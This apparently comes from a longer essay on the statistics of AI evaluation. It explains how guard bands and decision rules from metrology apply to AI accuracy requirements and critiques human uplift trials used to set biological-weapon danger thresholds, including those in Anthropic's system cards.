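The useless program has the higher accuracy because accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed melanoma is U times as bad, the program's mistakes add up to 20U and the detector's to 2U + 300, so the detector is better when U is more than about 17. Most people would probably put U far higher, since a false alarm usually means an unnecessary appointment and a missed melanoma can kill. But U can't be determined from test data, and even using such a factor is controversial, because it weighs a patient's death against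 the efficiency of a health service.

A developer can avoid choosing U by reporting recall and precision separately, but must then decide how low each may be, which involves the same trade-off. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues still see an advantage in separate figures, because a combined score such as the F-score makes it hard for an outsider to tell how much weight each kind of error received.

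### The test cases and the threshold

A system can fail badly for a small group without lowering its average accuracy much. Developers often build a test set with the right proportions of men and women, ethnic groups and ages. Getting every combination right, such as black women over 60, takes a very large set. A developer who can't build one that large has to decide which groups to measure well, and the system's errors for those groups are the most likely to be found.

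Developers usually estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, but resampling a test set can't show how the system performs on people who were never in the data, so the stated uncertainty doesn't account for them.

The threshold could be based on human performance, but doctors differ in accuracy, so someone has to choose between the average dermatologist and the best one. The threshold also depends on the system's role. A system that replaces yearly check-ups by a dermatologist should do better than the dermatologist, but a lower level may be enough for one that only helps general practitioners decide whom to refer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also ask how much of the uncertainty interval should lie above the threshold, and leave the question open.

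### Three rules for a result near the limit

Metrologists have long dealt with that last question, and in 2012 JCGM published a guide to it, JCGM 106. The guide distinguishes the tolerance limit, which the true value must meet, from the acceptance limit, which the measured value must meet. The gap between them is called the guard band.

Suppose a regulator requires 95% accuracy and a system gets 480 of 500 test cases right, or 96%. The standard error is √(0.96 × 0.04/500), or 0.88 percentage points. The one-sided 95% lower limit is 96 − 1.645 × 0.88, or about 94.6%. (The factor is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because the whole 5% chance of error is on one side.) With 2,000 cases and the same score, the lower limit is about 95.3%.

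| Rule | The system passes if | 96% on 500 cases | 96% on 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | The score is at least 95% | Pass | Pass |
| Guarded acceptance | The lower limit is at least 95% | Fail (94.6%) | Pass (95.3%) |
| Guarded rejection | The upper limit is at least 95% | Pass (97.4%) | Pass (96.7%) |

The normal approximation is unreliable near 100%, but Wilson's method gives lower limits of 94.3% and 95.2%, which lead to the same verdicts. The calculation covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test cases. Including other sources, such as the wording of prompts, would widen the guard band.

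Simple acceptance is also called "shared risk", because the developer and the user share the risk of a wrong decision. It usually comes with a cap on the uncertainty. For example, inspectors of measuring instruments have used a rule that the expanded uncertainty (two standard uncertainties) must be at most a third of the largest permitted error. If the permitted error is the 5% of wrong answers that the regulator allows, the cap is 1.7 points. The test with 500 cases has an expanded uncertainty of 1.75 points, which is slightly too high, and about 550 cases would be enough. UKAS's *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the UK's accreditation body, includes an example of such a "constrained" rule and an appendix on the problem with rules that ignore uncertainty altogether.

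An international standard for checking manufactured parts uses guarded acceptance by default, with a guard band of two standard uncertainties. A part that passes then has at most a 2.3% chance of being outside the limits. This slightly wider band would not change either verdict in the example.

Guarded rejection suits cases where an authority wants clear evidence before it punishes someone. JCGM gives the example of a police radar with an uncertainty of 2% of the measured speed. To be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h, the police should issue a ticket only at 107 km/h or more.

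### Passing a bad system or failing a good one

Each rule balances two risks differently. JCGM calls the risk of passing a bad item the consumer's risk and the risk of failing a good one the producer's risk. The table shows the chance that systems of different true accuracy pass a test of 500 cases when the requirement is 95%. The guard bands are about 1.6 points wide, so to pass, a system needs 467 right answers under guarded rejection, 475 under simple acceptance and 484 under guarded acceptance.

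| True accuracy | Guarded rejection | Simple acceptance | Guarded acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 75% | 20% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 95% | 55% | 3% |
| 96% | over 99% | 89% | 22% |
| 97% | over 99% | 99% | 67% |

Under guarded acceptance, the system with 94% accuracy almost never passes, but the one with 96% fails in 78% of tests. Moving the acceptance limit can reduce one of these risks only by increasing the other, whereas adding test cases can reduce both. With 2,000 cases and simple acceptance, the 94% system passes in 3% of tests and the 96% system fails in 1%.

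The number of wrong decisions a regulator makes also depends on the systems developers submit. Suppose 100 systems take the 500-case test, half with a true accuracy of 94% and half with 96%. Simple acceptance passes about 10 bad systems and fails about 5 good ones. Guarded acceptance passes almost no bad ones but fails about 39 good ones. If nearly all the systems had a true accuracy of 99%, the choice of rule would hardly matter.

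As with delegating a task to an agent, the probability threshold for passing a system depends on how harmful each mistake is relative to the other. If passing a bad system does harm A and failing a good one does harm B, passing has the lower expected harm when the probability that the system is good exceeds A/(A + B). For the system that scored 96% on 500 cases, the probability that it is good is about 87% by JCGM's formula, if little was known about it beforehand. The regulator should therefore pass it unless wrongly passing a system is more than about seven times as harmful as wrongly failing one. Guarded acceptance at the 95% level makes sense if wrongly passing a system is 19 times as harmful as wrongly failing one, simple acceptance if the two mistakes are equally harmful, and guarded rejection if wrongly failing a system is 19 times as harmful.

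This calculation treats every system below 95% as equally bad, although a system with 94.9% accuracy does hardly more harm than one with 95.1%. Mistakes very close to the limit therefore matter little. A regulator who can estimate how harm grows with the error rate could use that estimate directly. Under JCGM 106, choosing the limits is a business or policy decision.

### A guard band for an AI system underground

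In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) applied JCGM 106 to an AI system that locates people in a mine. Satellite signals don't reach underground, but ore distorts the Earth's magnetic field slightly differently in each place. The team trained models to recognise 95 combinations of place and walking direction in an old silver mine from the readings of a smartphone's magnetic sensor. They tested the same models again 34 months later, with a phone that had not been on the market when they collected the training data. By then the team could reach only 42 of the 95 combinations.

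Training has a random element, so they trained the same design up to 299 times and set two conditions for using it. The first is about precision, which here means how often the model is right when it names a given place, averaged over the reachable places. The 5% quantile of precision, which 95% of the trained models exceed, has to be more than five or ten times what random guessing would achieve. Ten times chance is 10/42, or 23.8%, and the result was 39.2%.

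The second condition limits how often a model outputs a place that people could no longer reach. Random guessing would do so 55.8% of the time, and the team set the limit at half that, 27.9%. The 95% quantile was 19.8%, so the design met both conditions.

The team describes the halving as a guard band and acknowledges that it applies only to the second condition. The first is "unguarded" because it compares an estimated quantile with the threshold without allowing for the estimate's uncertainty. Guarding it without assuming a particular distribution requires at least 59 trainings, because it takes 59 runs without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 5%. The worst model can then serve as a lower limit. The worst of the 299 had a precision of 38.1%, so the design also passes the guarded version of the first condition.

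The team set the guard band on the second condition by halving the guessing rate. Margins for uncertainty are usually a multiple of the measurement's uncertainty, so this guard band isn't really one. It makes the limit stricter, which may be sensible, but it doesn't show how likely a wrong decision is.

Repeating the training also captures only one source of uncertainty. When Platte and colleagues varied which of the 42 combinations counted, the 95% interval for precision ran from 33% to 48%, much wider than the spread between trainings but still above 23.8%. However, all the new data came from two walks through the mine, too few to estimate how much results vary from walk to walk.

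The threshold itself is a bigger concern, because a guard band cannot make up for a limit that is too lenient. At ten times chance, a model could be wrong about three-quarters of the times it names a place and still meet the first condition, which the team intends for identifying rescue zones. The team lets whoever deploys the system choose the multiple, and a mine rescue service would probably want a much higher one.

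### Who should bear the uncertainty

The AI Act does not prescribe any of the three rules. The main argument for guarded acceptance is that the developer can reduce the uncertainty by testing more, while a patient can't. To have a 95% chance of passing under this rule, a system with a true accuracy of 96% needs about 4,600 test cases, but one with 97% needs about 1,000. The developer can therefore raise its chance of passing by testing more or by improving the system, and both benefit the public.

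But the public also loses when a good system fails its assessment. If a hospital has no other way to screen for melanoma, a year's delay could cost lives. It may also be impossible to collect thousands of labelled cases of a rare disease, and small companies can least afford to try. JCGM also mentions measuring again as an alternative to accepting or rejecting. A regulator could allow limited use under supervision while the developer collects more cases.

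The burden of proof could reasonably change once a system is on the market. An authority that wants to fine a developer is in a similar position to the police with their radar, so it should probably use guarded rejection. With 500 cases and a score between about 93.4% and 96.6%, the developer then couldn't prove that the system meets the 95% requirement, and the authority couldn't prove that it doesn't.

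A guard band does little to protect the public unless someone other than the developer sets the threshold, or the developer commits to one before testing. Otherwise, a developer whose system fails at a threshold of 95% could declare 94% appropriate and pass with the same data, because the lower limit of the score is 94.6%. The same is true of danger thresholds for a model's abilities, except that the guard band lies below the threshold. Where no outside threshold exists, developers could at least declare the lower limit next to the score so that buyers can judge for themselves.

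Guarded acceptance would have its largest effect on small groups. Under simple acceptance, a system that gets 19 of 20 cases right for a group meets a 95% requirement. Guarded acceptance would require at least 59 cases from that group, even if the system got every one right, for the same reason the mine study needed 59 trainings. Developers would have to collect more data on groups they now hardly test.

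### Large test sets and relevant ones

One objection to guard bands is that they favor large test sets over relevant ones. A developer with 10,000 pictures from a single clinic needs a guard band of 0.4 points for a 95% requirement. A competitor with 500 pictures from the clinics that will use the system needs one of 1.6 points, although the smaller test is probably a better guide to its performance there.

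The mine study shows how misleading a large but unrepresentative test can be. Platte and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the original recordings into training and test data for 112 designs. The median precision was 99.2% with a random division, 79.7% when the test data came from a phone not used in training, and 53.2% when both the person and the phone were new. Precision was so high with the random division partly because many test samples were near copies of training samples, sharing up to 99.86% of their readings. Adding more such samples would have narrowed the interval around 99.2% without moving it closer to 53.2%.

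The objection applies to guard bands that cover only sampling error, but JCGM 106 does not limit them to that. It assumes that the evaluator has already corrected for known systematic effects and that the stated uncertainty includes the remaining ones. Suppose experts judge that accuracy in other clinics could differ from the single-clinic result by up to 3 points, and from the mixed-sample result by up to half a point. Dividing each bound by √3 and combining it with the sampling error gives guard bands of 2.9 points for the large test and 1.7 for the small one. The developer with 10,000 pictures would now need to score 97.9%, and the competitor 96.7%.

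The experts' bound is the weak point, because a developer has an incentive to choose a low one. A regulator could instead require a test at a few clinics that supplied no training data and base the bound on how much the results vary between them. Developers would then also have a reason to spend their testing budget on new clinics rather than on more pictures from the original clinic.

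## Human uplift trials and danger thresholds

The EU AI Act requires sufficient accuracy. For dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, AI developers instead set a threshold that a model should stay below unless it has extra safeguards. A human uplift trial is one way to find out how close a model is to such a threshold. It measures how much better people do at a task with an AI than without it.

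### How a trial works

In a human uplift trial, researchers recruit people who resemble the users they worry about, for example science graduates with no knowledge of weapons, and randomly assign them to two groups. The control group has ordinary resources, usually the internet. The other group also has an AI, often with its safeguards removed so that refusals don't hide what it can do. Everyone gets the same task and time limit, and experts grade the results, ideally without knowing who had the AI. Because the groups differ only by chance at the start, a large difference in their scores is probably due to the AI.

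Participants in an uplift trial do a harmless proxy for the real task. In a biology trial, they might write a plan that nobody carries out, and in a cybersecurity trial they might attack computers in a laboratory.

A benchmark can show that a model answers questions about viruses well, but not whether a beginner can use those answers or could have found them online anyway. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic gives this limitation as its reason for running human uplift trials that compare Claude with the internet. Anthropic focuses on biology because an attack with a virus could spread far beyond its target. As of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one published trial by Anthropic and none by six other companies.

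### The Claude Opus 4 trial

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes that trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed marking scheme.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
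| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable, and one of 5 times or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was below the acceptable limit, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out danger. It released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, and Sonnet 4 without them.

### Ratios with a small denominator

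Suppose a control group scores 10% and a group with an AI scores 30%, each with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The difference is 20 points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 34. The ratio is 3, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.1 to 8.4, so the AI might have barely raised the score or might have multiplied it by about eight.

The ratio is so uncertain because the control score is small. An error of 5 points is half of the control score but only a sixth of the other score. These relative uncertainties combine to √(0.50² + 0.17²) = 0.53. On a logarithmic scale, 1.96 × 0.53 corresponds to a factor of 2.8 in either direction.

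Even that interval understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that the logarithm of the ratio is normally distributed. Fieller's method assumes only that the two scores are normally distributed, and it gives an interval of 1.4 to 150. This interval is so wide because the control score could be close to zero, and dividing by a number close to zero can give almost any result.

More participants in the control group would help most. Halving the standard error of the control score narrows the first interval to 1.7–5.4, while halving the standard error of the AI group's score leaves it almost as wide, at 1.1–8.1.

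A ratio also doesn't show how well people did in absolute terms. An increase from 1% to 3% has the same ratio as one from 10% to 30%. The control group's score also limits how high the ratio can go. In the Opus 4 trial, the control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4 times, and no model could have reached the limit of 5. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means a score of 80%, a model could have met it at 3.2 times the control score, but if it means a gain of 80 percentage points, no model could have met it, because the largest possible gain was 75.

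The uncertainty of the 2.53 depends on what "±" means, which the card's account of the trial does not specify. The table gives intervals for three possible meanings, assuming nine people per group.

| Meaning of "± 13%" | 95% interval for the ratio | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the participants' scores | 1.8 to 3.6 | 26 to 50 points |
| 95% interval for the average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 20 to 56 points |
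| Standard error of the average | 0.8 to 7.6 | 2 to 74 points |

The last meaning is very unlikely. With nine people, a standard error of 13 points requires a standard deviation of 39, so nearly everyone in the control group would have had to score close to 0% or 100%. Under either of the other two meanings, the results support the conclusion that Opus 4 helped, and the range of uncertainty includes the limit of 2.8. If the control group had scored 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.8 with the same scores in the Claude group.

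### Where the limits come from

Anthropic says the figures of 2.8 and 5 come from its threat analysis. The card presents them next to the results, without a calculation or a date, so outsiders can't check whether Anthropic chose them before it saw the data. Publishing the limits and the marking scheme before the first participant starts would remove that doubt.

Expected harm is the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds times the damage each success does. If an AI triples the chance of success and changes nothing else, it triples the expected harm. A company that decides how much extra harm is acceptable could therefore work out the largest acceptable ratio of the success rate with the AI to the rate without it.

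But a plan's score is different from its chance of success. Suppose a project has three steps, and the scores of 25% and 63% are the chances of getting each step right. The chance of completing all three then rises from 1.6% to 25%, a factor of 16 rather than 2.5. Every participant in the Opus 4 trial made at least one critical mistake, so if success requires a plan without such mistakes, every group scored zero and the ratio is undefined. Anthropic says it isn't sure how uplift in a test translates to the real world, and it relies on a probabilistic model for its best estimates.

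A limit on uplift also applies only to the marking scheme it was set for. If Deloitte had doubled the available points by adding easy items that everyone got right, the scores of 25% and 63% would have become 62.5% and 81.5%, and the ratio would have fallen to 1.3. Deloitte updated its scheme between two rounds of testing, and Anthropic reports an uplift of 1.53 times for an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the new scheme. Rescoring old plans keeps the ratios comparable, but someone also has to check that 2.8 is still the right limit.

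### "No significant uplift" and uplift below a limit

A trial that finds no statistically significant uplift has not shown that the uplift is small. Suppose two groups of four people have the same average score, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 13 points. The estimated uplift is zero, but its 95% interval runs from about −22 to 22 points. A developer could accurately report "no significant uplift" from this trial, even though the result is consistent with the AI raising scores by 20 points.

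Claiming that the uplift is small instead requires the upper end of the interval to be below a limit the developer chose in advance. Medical researchers use the same reasoning in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an old one. The table applies both tests to four invented results, with a limit of 15 points.

| 95% interval for the uplift | Statistically significant | Shown to be below 15 points |
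|---|---|---|
| −22 to 22 points | No | No |
| −4 to 6 points | No | Yes |
| 2 to 12 points | Yes | Yes |
| 8 to 30 points | Yes | No |

The third result is much better evidence of safety than the first, though it may look alarming because it is significant. Treating "not significant" as "safe" would also give developers a reason to run small trials, which are less likely to detect an effect. A required upper limit gives them a reason to run larger ones.

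With the same standard deviation and a limit of 10 points, such a trial needs about 21 people per group for an 80% chance of success if the model has no effect, and about 84 per group if the model actually adds 5 points.

Two early studies show the problem. Anthropic cites a 2023 experiment that found no significant difference between attack plans written with a language model and plans written with only the internet. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in a real laboratory, in which eight people followed basic biology procedures, and saw no sign of uplift. As Anthropic says, the pilot was not strong evidence either way, because all the participants did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so an AI had little room to improve their results.

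### A result near the limit

When missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, a developer should use guarded acceptance, which means treating a model as dangerous unless the upper limit of its uplift is below the threshold.

Under this rule, the one-sided 95% upper limit for Opus 4 is 3.4 if "±" means a standard deviation and 4.0 if it means a 95% interval. Both are above 2.8, so Opus 4 fails. For Sonnet 4, the upper limits are 2.3 and just under 2.8. It passes under the first reading, but the second is too close to call because the normal approximation makes the upper limit slightly too low with so few people. Anthropic's decisions roughly match what guarded acceptance would have required, although Anthropic justified them in the card by how close the results were to the limit, not by a calculation.

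Simply comparing the estimate with the threshold would have cleared Opus 4. Under the first two meanings of "±", and assuming little prior knowledge of the true ratio, the chance that it was above 2.8 is about 30% to 35%. At those odds, clearing the model would have caused less expected harm than not clearing it only if missing a danger were less than about twice as bad as a false alarm. Hardly anyone would accept a factor that low for a weapon that could cause a pandemic.

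A larger trial might have settled the question, but with the same scores it would have needed just over 80 people per group to bring the upper limit below 2.8. Collecting more data also takes time, and in the meantime the developer has to either delay the model or release it with safeguards.

False alarms also do harm, because filters that block dangerous requests block some legitimate research too. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it prioritized catching dangerous requests over avoiding false alarms so that it could launch sooner, and promised to improve the filters' precision later. In some products, a less capable model answers the requests that the filters catch. A false alarm then does less harm than a refusal would, which strengthens the case for caution.

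### What Anthropic used in 2026

Anthropic defines two thresholds in words in its 2026 system cards. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. CB-1 closely resembles the 2025 threshold for ASL-3, but Anthropic now applies the safeguards without establishing that a model has crossed it. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic adds that knowing exactly whether a model has crossed the threshold matters less once the safeguards are in place.

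Trials with people continued, but some were very small. For Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 without the public safeguards, Anthropic had seven chemists work with the model and three with only the internet. It reported "significant uplift" over the control group. If the aim was to calculate a ratio, the control group should usually have been the larger one. In another trial, five teams of three worked on biological scenarios with the model and rated their own uplift as moderate to high. They were comparing their work with what they imagined they would have done without the model.

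The strongest sign that Mythos 5 might be close to CB-2 came from an exercise about protecting crops from a disease. Six biologists each worked with an expert in using language models. Two of the three teams with a general biologist outscored all three teams with a specialist, which Anthropic took to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But all six teams had the model, so the exercise did not measure how large that advantage is without it. With only three teams of each kind, specialists could also still be considerably better on average. In a repeat with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better.

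The graders estimated that the strategies would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams needed 16 hours with it. The uplift is the ratio of these times, and the uncertain one is again the time without the model, which nobody measured.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had experts rate uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. The scale is ordinal, so a 4 does not mean twice as much uplift as a 2. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes significant uplift as capabilities that a malicious actor could not find anywhere else. Taken literally, this means the control group would score zero, so an uplift ratio could not be calculated.

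Anthropic ran automated tests on Opus 5 instead of an uplift trial, because it considered Mythos 5 more capable in biology. On one of two long virology tasks, Opus 5 scored 0.802, barely above the 0.80 mark. In 2025, a score above 0.80 counted towards requiring ASL-3, and a score below 0.50 counted against it. By 2026, Anthropic called 0.80 a "benchmark of notable capability". Anthropic also reports the best score among several versions of Opus 5, which raises the figure. This would be misleading on a leaderboard, but it makes a test for danger more cautious.

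Ratios can also fail to show progress between models. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, average scores in a virology trial ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 with that model. The ratio is 2.5, about the same as Opus 4's a year earlier, although the trials may have differed too much to compare. The number of critical failures was more informative, averaging 6.6 for people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3 for people with Mythos Preview.

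### What practitioners worry about

In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. Six of the 16 studies they discussed were about biology, and the median study had 110 participants, several times as many as the Opus 4 trial.

The practitioners worried mainly about what the trials measure, not about the statistics. One concern was that the control group may not really work without AI, because many everyday tools now include it and participants can easily open a chatbot. Suppose the true scores are 10% without an AI and 30% with one, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses one. The control score rises to 15%, so the ratio between the groups' scores falls from 3 to 2 and the difference falls from 20 points to 15. Researchers can lend participants restricted laptops, or let them admit to cheating afterwards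 without a penalty.

Even control groups that follow the rules improve over time. If each new trial gives them the internet of the day, which contains more AI each year, the measured uplift can stay flat while people's actual abilities grow. One practitioner compared this to a frog in slowly heating water. In its 2025 card, Anthropic measures success relative to the tools available in 2023. This keeps the reference point fixed, but the 2023 conditions become harder to recreate every year.

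Other problems make uplift look smaller than it could become. A beginner who has never used an AI may gain little from one in a two-day trial and much more after six months of practice. A trial also covers only one route to the harm, so finding no uplift does not rule out uplift by another route. In one cybersecurity study, the model began refusing more requests after an unannounced update, so the researchers could no longer test the version they had planned to use.

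Paskov and colleagues conclude that no single study can settle whether a system is safe, and that decisions should rest on several studies with different designs. Even a narrow interval is therefore not enough to decide whether a system crosses a danger threshold if, for example, the participants are students and the concern is a determined attacker.

### Guidelines for trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, May 2026) gives more weight to the statistics. Its 33 guidelines include reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals and checking how far the result depends on the method of analysis. For a new claim that an AI causes an effect, the paper sets the significance level at 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05.

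The smallest trials cannot produce a result that is significant at the 0.005 level. Ten people can be split into groups of seven and three in 120 ways, so even if all seven chemists with Mythos 5 had outscored all three without it, a rank-based test could not give a p-value below 1/120, or about 0.008.

The strict significance level reduces the chance of announcing an uplift that doesn't exist, which makes sense for a company advertising a productivity tool. In a test for danger, missing a real uplift is the worse mistake, and a stricter level makes it more likely if a developer treats a non-significant result as reassuring. The interval avoids this problem because readers can compare its upper end with the limit, whatever the significance level.

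In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, published on 24 November 2026, NIST asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on the first draft of its guidance, SP 2400-801. ("SI", for super intelligence, is NIST's current term for AI.) The final guidance would help most with thresholds if it required developers to publish both groups' scores, the number of people in each group, the meaning of any "±", and a limit fixed before the trial.

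### Whether expert judgement should come first

Given these problems, one could argue that expert judgement should outweigh any single number. Experts can consider many routes to a weapon at once and recognise when a high-scoring plan would fail for one simple reason. Anthropic already worked this way in part of its 2025 testing. Deloitte's specialists questioned Opus 4 over three days and, instead of applying a fixed threshold, wrote a report on whether releasing it without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. Expert judgement may be the only way to assess CB-2, because nobody can run a controlled trial with enough world-leading specialists.

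But experts disagree, and outsiders can't easily check their reasoning. Of the three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. A threshold defined in words can also shift without anyone noticing. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. A company that wants to release a product may be tempted to resolve such doubts in its own favour.

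A developer could combine a numerical threshold with expert judgment by letting experts add safeguards but not waive those the threshold requires. Safeguards would apply whenever the upper limit of the uplift is above the threshold, and experts could still require them when it is below, for example because the trial left out an important route. This would cause more false alarms than either method alone, which is acceptable as long as a missed danger is much worse. The rule would need an exception for trials that turn out to be faulty, and someone outside the company should decide when the exception applies.
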